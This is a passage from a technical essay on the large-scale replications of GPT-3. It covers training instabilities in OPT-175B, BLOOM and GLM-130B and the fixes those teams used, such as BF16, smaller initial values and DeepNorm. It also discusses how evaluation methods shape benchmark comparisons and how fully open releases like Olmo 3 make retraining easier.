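Zhang and colleagues suggest why such records are rare. A team that changes a setting mid-run usually can't afford to repeat the run without the change, so it never learns how much the change mattered and leaves the episode out of its paper. Even the unusually frank OPT paper leaves out a good deal. It lists ReLU as the activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer) for all the models. But in a Hacker News thread that nharada started, an anonymous reader of the logbook remarked that Meta's engineers had swapped activation functions along the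 way. Someone who read only the paper would not know that they had tried another one or why they gave it up.

### BigScience's failed runs at 104 billion parameters

BigScience was struggling with the same problem that autumn. It had uploaded data from a trial model with 104 billion parameters to *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) by September 24, and was still adding more on November 30. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes several months of work on this model as "a complete failure".

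BigScience's notes on its 104B run, *tr8-104B-wide*, describe "a very stop-n-go experimental training with no intention to complete it". Its *Research workshop on large language models* gives the purpose as learning how to deal with instabilities. The team even made instabilities more likely by giving the model only 32 layers, each 16,384 wide, for a width-to-depth ratio of 512 when 150 to 200 was normal. The trials exposed the problem before the final run, as BigScience wanted, but months of adjustments didn't produce a model that trained reliably.

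One cause was the starting values. Megatron's default standard deviation was 0.02, and Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, recall that the model never got past the first few thousand steps until the team found out that this was far too large. Some rough arithmetic shows why. Each number a layer computes is a sum over *h* inputs, where *h* is the width. If the inputs are of about size 1 and the weights have standard deviation *σ*, the sum has a typical size of

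$$\sigma\sqrt{h}$$

The default *σ* gives a sum of size 1 at a width of 2,500, so the numbers don't grow, but at 16,384 it gives about 2.6, and they grow in every such multiplication unless something else limits them. A default that works well in a small model can therefore ruin a large one even when the code has no errors. For a later version of the model, with a width of 11,600, the team set *σ* to about 0.006. For BLOOM, it used the formula *σ* = √(1/(3*h*)), where *h* is the width, which gives 0.0048. The formula came from a 530-billion-parameter model trained by Microsoft and Nvidia.

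For GPT-3's width, that formula gives 0.0052, close to the 0.006 that Meta had copied from Nvidia's example script. Both teams used Megatron, but BigScience had to work out its value from failed runs.

BigScience's second discovery came from experiments with bitsandbytes, a public software library. Adding a layer normalization directly after the embeddings made training much more stable. *Lessons learned*, BigScience's summary of the trials, also has partial successes and failures:

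- Halving the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵ helped, but the loss still spiked at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover. The team then put this approach on hold.
- The engineers could sometimes get past a bad patch by going back to a checkpoint and skipping the data that came next.
- Shuffling the data differently usually just moved the problem elsewhere.
- A longer warmup, a different ratio of width to depth and a different optimizer constant did not help. Neither did curriculum learning, which starts with short passages of text and lengthens them.

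One failed remedy was aimed directly at overflow. Attention multiplies a query vector *q* by a key vector *k* and then divides by a constant *s*. In FP16 the product can overflow before the division happens. The engineers tried dividing both vectors first:

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{s}}\cdot\frac{k}{\sqrt{s}} = \frac{q\cdot k}{s}$$

The result is mathematically the same, but the intermediate numbers are smaller. The runs still diverged, so overflow at this one point can't fully explain why.

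### A different number format

The 104-billion-parameter model ran on Nvidia's older V100 GPUs, which do not support BF16, another 16-bit format. BF16 has three more bits for the exponent than FP16 and three fewer for the digits. It can therefore represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, as ordinary 32-bit numbers can, but only coarsely. For example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256 in BF16. The software can avoid most of this rounding error by summing gradients in 32 bits.

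For BLOOM itself, BigScience got A100 GPUs, which do support BF16. Olatunji Ruwase, one of the outside engineers who helped the project, began writing the BF16 optimizer code in January 2022, and the team was still fixing bugs shortly before training started in March. BigScience based its decision to use BF16 on its own trials and on private advice from the developers of Megatron and DeepSpeed, who had reached the same conclusion from the 530-billion-parameter model. Meta did not release OPT and its logbook until May, two months into BLOOM's run, so the published record could not yet have helped.

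BLOOM's final run had a single loss spike, from which it quickly recovered. Le Scao and colleagues credit BF16 with solving the problem. The evidence supports this but is not conclusive, because BLOOM also had the smaller starting values and the normalization after the embeddings. Bekman and Foreman consider the starting values one of the crucial reasons the run went smoothly. Le Scao and colleagues suspect that BF16 may have made the extra normalization unnecessary. BigScience kept the normalization as a precaution, although its tests had shown that it made models slightly worse.

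### Choosing BLOOM's design from small models

Those tests were part of a series on models with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of BLOOM's size. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* compared the designs in the series by their average accuracy on 27 tasks, on which random guessing scores 33.3%.

| Design choice | Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
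| How the model tracks positions | OSCAR, 112 billion tokens | None 41.23; learned 41.71; rotary 41.46; ALiBi 43.70 |
| Activation function | The Pile, 112 billion tokens | GELU 42.79; SwiGLU 42.95 |
| Normalization after the embeddings | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | Without 43.46; with 42.24 |

ALiBi, the clear winner for positions, has no position vectors at all. It lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to how far apart they are. For a query at position *i*, a key at position *j* and attention head number *a* out of *n*, the score is

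$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m_a\,(i-j), \qquad m_a = 2^{-8a/n}$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The penalty *m* falls from 0.95 in the first of BLOOM's 112 heads to 1/256 in the last, so some heads focus on nearby words and others can still use distant ones.

The team chose GELU over SwiGLU because SwiGLU ran more slowly. It later found that the slowdown came mostly from a layer width of 5,456, which does not divide evenly across a GPU's processing units. By then it had settled on GELU, but it advised others to use SwiGLU.

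Training on the Pile also produced test scores about one point higher than training on OSCAR, a filtered collection of web pages. BigScience still took 38% of BLOOM's text from a newer version of OSCAR, partly because it needed a large amount of text.

It is uncertain how far such results carry over to a model more than a hundred times larger. Le Scao and colleagues cite later research that found some activations become unusually large in models above about 6.7 billion parameters, which tests at 1.3 billion could not have revealed. Small tests also led some teams to different designs. Zeng and colleagues compared ALiBi with rotary encoding for GLM-130B and chose rotary. BigScience could not have predicted the divergences from any test at 1.3 billion parameters, so it also needed the 104-billion-parameter trials.

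### BLOOM's bugs at full scale

BLOOM's training started on March 11, 2022 (BigScience, 2022), on 48 machines with eight GPUs each and four more in reserve. The engineers remember the two months before that date as the hardest part. Several faults appeared only when they first used all 48 machines together. The software froze until they made each GPU finish one operation before sending it the next, and it froze again until they split the optimizer's work into smaller groups.

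Once the run was under way, one or two GPUs failed each week. The software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure erased an hour and a half of training on average, and a reserve machine took over. Bugs caused longer delays. On May 18, the run froze during a routine measurement on held-out text, as it had done before. This time the engineers had a tool that recorded what each process was doing, and Daniel Hesslow used its output to trace the fault to the part of PyTorch that loads data. PyTorch's developers had supposedly fixed that bug already, but stas00 (2022) noted in the code change *deadlock workaround* that it was still there and added a way around it. The BLOOM paper covers this episode and others like it in one sentence, about bugs and disk problems that stopped training for five to ten hours.

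### GLM-130B's cure

The Tsinghua team wanted GLM-130B to be at least as good as GPT-3. The model has 130 billion parameters and was trained on Chinese and English text, but it uses a different design, which learns by filling in blanks, so it is similar to GPT-3 and not a replication. The team also had A100 GPUs but stayed with FP16, because BF16 used about 15% more memory in tests and the team wanted people with older GPUs to be able to run the model.

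It paid for that choice with more than 30 failed trials at around 100 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues tried several existing arrangements of layer normalization, and none of them kept the runs stable. The arrangement that worked was DeepNorm, a recent invention. In the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running vector, whose values can grow very large in a deep network. DeepNorm multiplies the incoming vector *x* by √(2*N*), where *N* is the number of layers, adds the layer's output and then normalizes the sum:

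$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(\sqrt{2N}\,x + f(x)\right)$$

For GLM-130B's 70 layers, the multiplier is about 11.8. The normalization keeps the values within bounds, and the large multiplier limits how much any single layer can change the vector.

Spikes still occurred, and the team noticed that the gradients usually jumped a few steps before the loss did. The jumps came mostly from the embeddings, whose gradients early in training were often orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. The cure is one line of code. It replaces each embedding *e* with

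$$\alpha\, e + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{stop}(e)$$

where "stop" tells the software to treat its argument as a constant when it computes gradients. The two terms add up to *e*, so the model's output doesn't change, but the gradient that reaches the embeddings shrinks by the factor *α*. With *α* at 0.1, most of the spikes disappeared. The final run, from May 6 to July 3, 2022, diverged three times at a late stage, and each time the team got it going again by shrinking the gradient further.

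Zeng and colleagues contrast their method with Meta's manual adjustments and with BigScience's normalization, which reduces accuracy somewhat. The contrast with Meta is fair. However, they also describe BLOOM's training as full of spikes caused by FP16. That description fits BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trials but not BLOOM's final run.

### Which problems recurred and which were local

| Problem | Where it occurred |
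|---|---|
| Loss divergence with FP16 | OPT-175B, BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trials, GLM-130B |
| Instability starting in the embeddings | BigScience's trials, GLM-130B |
| Hardware failures during the run | OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B |
| Uneven memory use because of the embeddings | BLOOM, GLM-130B |
| Full disks | GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM |
| Starting values too large | BigScience's trials |
| Text sources that make gradients jump | OPT-175B |
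| Freezing at 48 machines; PyTorch loading bug | BLOOM |
| Jobs that only one person could control | BLOOM |

BigScience and a team at Tsinghua independently solved the problem of uneven GPU memory use in nearly the same way. BLOOM, the BigScience model, had a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, which made its embeddings larger than a whole layer (7.2 gigabytes against 4.9). The GPUs that held them would have run out of memory while others had plenty to spare. BigScience therefore counted the embeddings at each end of the model as a layer, which together with 70 ordinary layers made 72 units to distribute. The Tsinghua team planned for 72 layers and removed one at each end to make room for the embeddings, which also left 70 ordinary layers.

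Teams can pass on what they learn about such recurring problems, and to some extent they have. A rebuilding team could learn from a short list of warnings to use BF16 instead of FP16, if its chips support BF16, which the RedPajama team's did not. But the problem has returned with newer formats that save still more memory and time. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025) found consistent instabilities with them. Embeddings are also still a suspected cause. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* suggests that shrinking embeddings may have helped destabilize one of Ai2's 7-billion-parameter models.

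Documentation of these problems is still patchy. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published reports for covering what worked but leaving out the loss spikes and late-night debugging. Practical teaching fills some of the gap. Foreman's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) allots about an hour of a 90-minute class at Argonne National Laboratory in August 2026 to keeping a training run going until it finishes.

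Some problems came from a team's particular machines and working arrangements. On BLOOM's supercomputer, only the person who had started a job could stop it, so the engineers built a switch that let their colleagues stop it too. Hardware failed on every cluster, but at different rates. At BLOOM's rate, a cluster the size of Meta's would have lost three to five GPUs a week, while Meta took about eleven machines a week out of service. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since Meta may have removed machines that turned out to be sound. Still, a team that planned its spare machines from BLOOM's experience would have run short on Meta's cluster.

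## How close did the GPT-3 replications come to the original?

Meta's OPT-175B roughly matched the original GPT-3 on most standard tests, and BigScience's BLOOM roughly matched it on English tasks. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B scored lower. Yet some people who used OPT thought it was much worse than GPT-3. It is hard to tell who was right, because running a test differently can change a model's score by more than the gaps between these models.

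### Comparing with a model that only OpenAI could run

Outsiders could use the GPT-3 scores in OpenAI's paper, but they had to reconstruct a test procedure that OpenAI had only partly published. They could also test GPT-3 themselves through the paid interface, without being sure that it was still the model in the paper. Zhang and colleagues at Meta suspected that the interface had added safety controls. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a large Stanford comparison known as HELM, warned that companies might update such models during the tests, but assumed that they had not.

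Using the interface also cost money. Black and colleagues left GPT-3 out of one set of tests on GPT-NeoX-20B because they couldn't afford the queries. The Stanford team's queries to the largest original GPT-3 model cost $8,440, which OpenAI covered with credits.

### Meta's own comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on 16 language tasks, using the GPT-3 paper's prompts and comparing the results mainly with its published scores. They report that with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on three. On the other three (CB, BoolQ and WSC), scores for both model families were erratic and didn't reliably improve with model size.

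"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" reports that OPT did worse than GPT-3 on three tasks but names only two: ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and MultiRC, a reading comprehension test. "Three" may be a slip, since the paper compares the models on 16 tasks and the other groups account for 14 of them. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and always beat it on one, WIC, while on three others both models' results varied unpredictably with model size.

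The erratic results are partly a matter of small samples. CB has 56 test questions and WSC has 104. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points on CB and 4.9 on WSC. Two equally good models could easily score ten points apart on CB. On BoolQ and WSC, both OPT and GPT-3 scored about as well as a program that always gives the more common answer, so these tests provide little evidence about which model is better.

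MultiRC is the most informative case. Meta's team ran OpenAI's Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, through its own test setup and could not reproduce the score OpenAI had published for it. At least some of OPT's apparent deficit on this task therefore came from the test setup. Running Davinci on all 16 tasks would have helped show how many other comparisons had the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues left two tasks out of their averages because MultiRC seemed to favor GPT-3 and WIC seemed to favor OPT. They also found GPT-3's published WIC scores questionable for a task with only two possible answers. Because the omitted tasks seemed to favor different models, the omissions don't obviously bias the averages toward OPT, but the claim that OPT matches GPT-3 on average is based on 14 tasks.

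The parity is also less certain when the prompt includes worked examples. The text of the OPT paper describes the two families as performing similarly in that case, but OPT lags behind GPT-3 according to the caption on the chart of the same results. This ambiguity is awkward because learning from a few examples in the prompt was the ability OpenAI named in its paper's title.

### How much the test procedure matters

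EleutherAI's volunteers found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, depend heavily on how the model is tested. The recommended method is to show the model the question with its lettered answers and check which letter it gives the highest probability. The volunteers also tried comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves, for example "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" instead of "C". EleutherAI reports that this raised scores by about as much as scaling a model from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters would. A team that used the second method for its own model and the recommended one for GPT-3 could therefore make a model one twenty-sixth the size of GPT-3 appear to match it.

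Liang and colleagues tested three methods systematically. In the "separate" method, the software scores each answer *a* to a question *q* by its probability, ln *p*(*a* | *q*). Some answers are likely simply because they are common phrases, so the "calibrated" method subtracts the answer's probability on its own:

$$\ln p(a \mid q) - \ln p(a)$$

In the "joint" method, the model answers with a letter. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% with the separate method, 54.8% with the calibrated method and 30.2% with the joint method, barely better than guessing.

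Using the same method for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models do best with different methods. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, OPT scored 58.6% and an Anthropic model scored 55.8% with the calibrated method. With the joint method, OPT's score fell to 30.9% and the Anthropic model's rose to 69.6%.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much. One formatting change lowered BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5% on a task that involves answering questions about a given passage. On the same task, the original GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 out of 1 with three random sets of worked examples. Scores on this task were unusually volatile, and most models were fairly steady on most tasks. But GPT-3 was one of only four models out of 28 whose scores typically varied by 0.03 or more, so a single run of the original is an unreliable basis for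 judging a replication.

Scores also differ when different organizations test the same model. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) compares Bloomberg's scores for two open models on finance tasks with scores from a public test framework. The average for OPT-66B, a smaller sibling of OPT-175B, was 20% lower in the public framework. GPT-NeoX-20B's average barely changed, although its score on one sentiment task was 46% higher. OPT-66B's advantage over GPT-NeoX-20B therefore depends a good deal on which test procedure is used.

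Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that developers' MMLU scores were still hard to compare, and published every prompt and answer from its own tests.

Rethink Priorities' strict definition of a replica requires scores within 2% of the original's. This definition only makes sense if the same team tests both models in the same way.

### Stanford's test of the three models

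HELM comes closest to such a test. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organizations, including OPT-175B, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-3. They used 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions, summarizing news and detecting toxic comments. Every model got the same prompts, with five worked examples where they fit, and the team ran each test three times with different sets of examples. They measured accuracy and six other properties, including toxicity and robustness to typing errors.

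The team tested several versions of GPT-3. The relevant one is "davinci (175B)", which corresponds to the model in the 2020 paper. The team listed it separately from text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. None of the replicators had tried to reproduce that extra training.

To rank the models, the team calculated how often each one beat the others. With *M* models, *S* scenarios and accuracy *A*, the win rate of model *i* is

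$$W_i = \frac{1}{S(M-1)}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\left[A_{i,s} > A_{j,s}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if model *i* was more accurate than model *j* on scenario *s* and 0 otherwise. A model that wins half its comparisons scores 0.5. The measure ignores the size of each win, and it changes when someone adds or removes a model, so it is better for spotting large differences than for separating neighbors.

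OPT-175B was the most accurate of the ten open models. OPT-175B, BLOOM and the original GPT-3 all ranked in the top ten overall for accuracy, each winning more than 55% of its comparisons, though BLOOM was near the bottom of that group. GPT-NeoX-20B did not make the top ten, nor did any other model with fewer than 50 billion parameters. Text-davinci-002 ranked first, winning more than 90% of its comparisons.

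Le Scao and colleagues conclude from the same results that BLOOM was roughly on par with the original GPT-3 and behind OPT. If so, OPT was slightly ahead of the model it was meant to match. Some individual results fit that conclusion. OPT scored 29.4% on a test of reasoning in plain language, higher than any other text model except text-davinci-002, and it came second of all the models on one of the two summarization tasks.

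There are two reasons for caution about OPT's lead over the original GPT-3. The lead may be small compared with the variation between prompts, and the models may have seen some of the test material during training. OpenAI disclosed limited overlap between GPT-3's training text and six of the core scenarios. Liang and colleagues list no such overlap for OPT on these scenarios, but their list depends on what each developer chose to check and report.

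*BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for finance, reports a comparison less favorable to the replications. GPT-3 beat BLOOM, OPT-66B and GPT-NeoX-20B on MMLU with five worked examples. But Bloomberg did not test OPT-175B, and it apparently took GPT-3's scores from elsewhere instead of running the model itself, so the original difficulty applies here too.

### GPT-NeoX-20B and a bug in merging files

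EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B clearly improved on the group's earlier GPT-J, which had matched the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. With five worked examples, GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher than GPT-J on 11 of 14 tasks. For example, it answered 34.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for GPT-J. Both models scored close to chance on the other three tasks, which were all rounds of a difficult test of logical inference.

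GPT-NeoX-20B's gap to the full GPT-3 is harder to quantify. Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*, a page in the research group's collection of benchmark results, lists GPT-3 at 78% on HellaSwag, while Black and colleagues report 53.8% for GPT-NeoX-20B. But OPT's scores with the separate and calibrated methods also differ by about 24 points. Without knowing that the GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX-20B tests used the same procedure, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

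The volunteers at first understated their model's performance. Their announcement put it behind FairSeq Dense 13B, a smaller model from Meta, on standard tests such as HellaSwag. They then found that a bug in the code for merging the model's many files into fewer had made the merged copy perform worse than the original. They used the unmerged model for their paper, but EleutherAI says people still asked why the model's performance was disappointing.

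Even after the correction, GPT-NeoX-20B trailed the best FairSeq model on HellaSwag when given five worked examples. The FairSeq model scored 55.9%, about two points more. The episode shows that a replication can fail at the last step, after the expensive training has gone well. The volunteers noticed the problem because they could compare two copies of their own model, whereas a team with only a merged copy might have blamed its data.

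### Why Cottier changed his mind about OPT

Ben Cottier, who wrote Rethink Priorities' case studies, classed OPT-175B as a successful replication, mainly because of Meta's benchmark results. Readers objected that people who had worked with both models often found OPT much worse than GPT-3, and sometimes even worse than GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier replied that he probably would not count OPT as a success if he were starting again, and that he had missed important evidence in the months before the study came out.

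These complaints came from conversations, blogs and social media, not from controlled tests. Some people may also have been comparing OPT with the wrong GPT-3. By late 2022, OpenAI was offering text-davinci-002, which scored 65.1% on the plain-language reasoning test where OPT scored 29.4%. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022), their own summary of HELM, describes further training with human feedback as highly effective and notes that the details of companies' methods were not public. But comparison with the wrong GPT-3 can't explain why anyone preferred GPT-NeoX-20B to OPT, since neither model had such training.

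Meta's researchers had noticed some of the problems themselves. When they gave OPT an instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also repeated itself and got stuck in loops. They thought other large language models shared these limitations, but did not measure how often GPT-3 did the same.

Meta's team also measured differences in behavior that multiple-choice averages would not reveal. OPT was more likely than Davinci to produce toxic text. It scored worse on one test of stereotyping (69.5 to Davinci's 67.2, where lower is better) and nearly the same on another. OPT was much better at recognizing hate speech. In one version of that test, it scored 0.759 out of 1 and Davinci scored 0.354, though Meta's team thought safety controls in OpenAI's interface might have lowered Davinci's score.

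### Four standards of match

People who disagree about whether OPT replicated GPT-3 often use different standards. A replication can match the original in size, loss, average benchmark score, or how it behaves when people use it.

| Standard | OPT-175B | BLOOM | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Same | Nearly the same | About one ninth |
| Loss on HELM's text collections | Better than GPT-3 | Better than GPT-3 | Better than GPT-3 |
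| Benchmark average | About equal | About equal on HELM | Lower |
| Behavior in use | More toxic; some users found it much worse | Slightly more toxic than the average model on HELM | Some users preferred it to OPT |

HELM's loss results are misleading. OPT, BLOOM and EleutherAI's models best predicted its three text collections, but all of them had trained on text from one of the three, the Pile. Even GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was among the leaders, though it was far less accurate than GPT-3 on most tasks. Liang and colleagues found that loss on the Pile predicted accuracy poorly across different families of models. A fair comparison of loss requires text that neither model has trained on, and outsiders can't check whether a model trained on a text without access to its training data.

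Matching GPT-3's size is the easiest standard to meet and the poorest indicator of quality. Behavior in use matters most to someone who wants to rebuild a useful system, but the evidence on it is the weakest.

### What might explain the shortfalls

GPT-NeoX-20B fell short of GPT-3 because OpenAI used more than five times as much computation to train GPT-3. Researchers and users have suggested several causes for the shortfalls of OPT and BLOOM, which were as big as GPT-3.

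**Too few tokens.** Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs may have trained on too little text. That can explain why GPT-3 and OPT both fell short of what 175 billion parameters could achieve, but not why OPT would be worse, since Meta planned to train on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI had used. OPT had only about 180 billion tokens of distinct text, so the run would have gone through it about 1.7 times. EleutherAI saw no harm from repeating the Pile to a similar extent, so repetition is unlikely to have caused a large gap.

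Multilingual training probably lowered BLOOM's accuracy in English somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Much of BLOOM's training text was not in English, and nearly all of these tests are. EleutherAI's *Pythia* (2023) compares small versions of BLOOM and OPT, and the results fit this explanation. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of an English passage, BLOOM-3B got 51.8% right and OPT-2.7B got 63.6%. Even OPT's 350-million-parameter model beat BLOOM's 1.1-billion-parameter one. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the gap between BLOOM-3B and OPT-2.7B was only three points. These comparisons use the same test procedure, but the models also differ in design and in the rest of their training text. GLM-130B, which trained on both Chinese and English, was still among HELM's ten most accurate models.

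Meta's changes to OPT's learning rate during training visibly affected its held-out loss, but without a run without them to compare, nobody can tell whether they made the final model worse. BLOOM's training run was much smoother, yet BLOOM still scored lower than OPT on HELM.

**Data quality.** Meta's researchers suspected that better and more varied text explained why PaLM, a large Google model, outperformed others even after allowing for size, but they did not test this. OPT's training data left out the Pile's computer code, yet OPT beat BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had both trained on code, on the plain-language reasoning test. However, HELM's best reasoners were models that OpenAI had trained further on code.

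The data explanation is more convincing for OPT's behavior. A good part of its training text came from unmoderated Reddit discussions, which earlier research found to contain more stereotypes and discriminatory language than sources such as Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues think this made OPT both more likely to produce toxic text and better at recognizing it. To confirm that, someone would have to train a comparable model without the Reddit data.

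## What changes when the data, code and logs are released too?

A team whose copy performs worse than the original usually can't tell whether its data, code or settings caused the shortfall. That is why nobody has settled what held back OPT and BLOOM. If the original's makers release their data, code and logs, another team can rule out causes one at a time. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, describe how Google engineers used such a release to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2 with different software and chips. Their copy matched Ai2's model very closely over the two training stages they repeated.

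### RedPajama's guesses about LLaMA's data

RedPajama, an attempt to recreate LLaMA's training data, is an intermediate case. Weber and colleagues had Meta's description of the data but not the data itself, so they had to guess many details.

| Part of the data | What Meta disclosed | What the RedPajama team did |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Five snapshots from 2017 to 2020, without saying which | Took one snapshot from each year from 2019 to 2023 |
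| Quality filter for Common Crawl | A simple classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, without details | Trained its own classifier on 300,000 such pages |
| GitHub | Projects under three licenses, filtered by unspecified rules | Wrote its own rules on line length, file type and the share of letters and digits |
| Wikipedia | Copies from June to August 2022 | Used a copy from March 2023 |
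| Books | No method for finding near-duplicates | Chose a standard method, SimHash |

Some of the differences came from the team's own choices rather than from gaps in Meta's description. The team picked one Common Crawl snapshot from each of the five years before its project started, so three of the five fall outside the period Meta gave. The two collections must therefore differ a good deal in content, although they are about the same size.

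RedPajama also changed after its release. The first version included Books3, a collection of books from the Pile, but the team later removed Books3 because of copyright problems. People who download RedPajama today can't get exactly what the first users got.

Weber and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored below LLaMA on the HELM benchmarks. They report that it lagged only on tasks that compare the probabilities of candidate answers, and did about as well as LLaMA when it had to write an answer out. Their published scores match this only loosely. LLaMA leads by an average of about 10 points on the four probability-comparison tasks, but it also leads by about 2 points on the other twelve.

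On a second set of tests, which used EleutherAI's software, the two models are nearly tied at 68.8%. But the tie depends on LLaMA's unusually low score of 52.5% on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions on which comparable models scored around 70%. Without that test, LLaMA leads by 2.4 points.

Someone would have to train the same model once on Meta's text and once on RedPajama's to find out how much of the gap came from the data, and only Meta had both. RedPajama was still useful to others. Ai2 included RedPajama's scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts in Dolma, the dataset used to train the first OLMo models.

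### What Ai2 releases with Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3's weights, data, code, checkpoints and logs, which it collectively calls the "model flow". For each stage of the base model's training, Ettinger and colleagues published the exact tokens the model trained on and the larger pool of text Ai2 selected them from. The pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens. The code includes the software for removing duplicates and mixing sources.

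Replication is easier with the final mixes than with the pools alone, because a mix can repeat some documents several times and leave others out. A team that had only the pool would have to guess the proportions, much as the RedPajama team did. Ai2 also publishes the configuration file that controlled each run, so an error like the wrong learning rate in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper matters less.

The logs allow a much finer comparison than benchmark scores do. Meta's team could compare OPT with GPT-3 only after a two-month training run. A team retraining Olmo 3 can compare its loss with Ai2's from the first day and stop if the curves diverge.

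The release has some gaps. According to the model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, a later and larger version, Ai2 could release only the last few checkpoints because of a problem with saving them. Outsiders therefore can't follow that model's final training stage from start to finish.

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that most open-weight models come without their training text or a complete recipe, so researchers can't fully reproduce them. They trained their own model from scratch on AMD chips and released its data mixtures, code and checkpoints. It scored higher on average than Olmo 3 7B. The model is a new design and not a copy, but its release means that a complete public recipe now exists for AMD's hardware as well as Nvidia's.

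Ai2 has kept releasing its tools. In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced new training code for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Ai2 designed the code for models of up to roughly a trillion parameters. At the end of November, *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presented five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A group with modest computing power could practice the whole pretraining process on models that small.

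### How Ai2 got to a stable recipe

Ai2's team had failed runs of its own before Olmo 3, and someone who retrains the model starts with the fixes already made. Nathan Lambert, who works on the project, introduced an interview with its other leads as an account of "our path to stability and some failed runs along the way".

Two of them concern normalization, the rescaling step that had given BigScience and the GLM-130B team so much trouble. The usual design normalizes what goes into each part of a layer. Olmo 3 normalizes what comes out, so a part that computes the function *f* turns its input *x* into

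$$x + \mathrm{Norm}(f(x))$$

This keeps any one layer from adding a very large vector, however large the numbers inside the layer become. GLM-130B's DeepNorm had a similar purpose but normalized the sum. Olmo 3 also normalizes the query and key vectors before attention multiplies them, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large.

Another fix deals with repetitive text, such as a web page that repeats the same few characters hundreds of times. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a documentation page for Google's training software, gives the exact rule. If any sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 times or more within a training passage, the software sets the loss for the whole passage to zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Meta had handled troublesome text in OPT's training data more bluntly, by dropping entire sources.

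Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in BF16 throughout, which avoids the overflow problems of FP16. It doubled the length of the training passages from OLMo 2's 4,096 tokens to 8,192. To limit the extra computation, it restricted three of every four layers so that each token attends only to the 4,096 tokens before it. The remaining layers, including the last, use the full passage.

The data comes in stages, with the material that matters most for reasoning and coding near the end.

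| Stage | Tokens for the 7B model | Main contents | Has Google repeated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | Web pages, scientific PDFs, computer code | Yes |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | The best pretraining text, with added mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning | Yes |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | Long documents mixed with midtraining text | No |
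| Post-training | Varies by version | Example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, problems with checkable solutions | No |

To choose these mixtures, Ai2 needed a way to learn from small, cheap models. Small models score near chance on many benchmarks, as BigScience's did when it tested designs for BLOOM. Ai2's alternative was to measure how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, even when it would not have chosen that answer. For a correct answer that is *B* bytes long, the score in bits per byte is

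$$-\frac{1}{B}\log_2 p(\text{answer})$$

and lower is better. If a model gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, it scores exactly 1. The measure can improve steadily while the model still gets every question wrong. Ettinger and colleagues checked it on 25 small models and on 70 larger ones from other developers. They then based decisions about the data on models with at most 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training.

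Ai2 developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter version. That worked for pretraining, but post-training was less predictable. There is less theory to guide post-training, so Ai2 had to search again for suitable learning rates and other settings for each base model. Another team whose base model came out slightly different might therefore have to repeat part of that search, even with all of Ai2's files.

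### How Google repeated the training

Amirkhanyan and colleagues wanted to know whether their software, MaxText, could reproduce a model that someone else had trained in PyTorch on GPUs. MaxText is written in JAX and runs on Google's TPUs. They chose Olmo 3 because it was a modern model with a complete public record and an independent training run to compare with.

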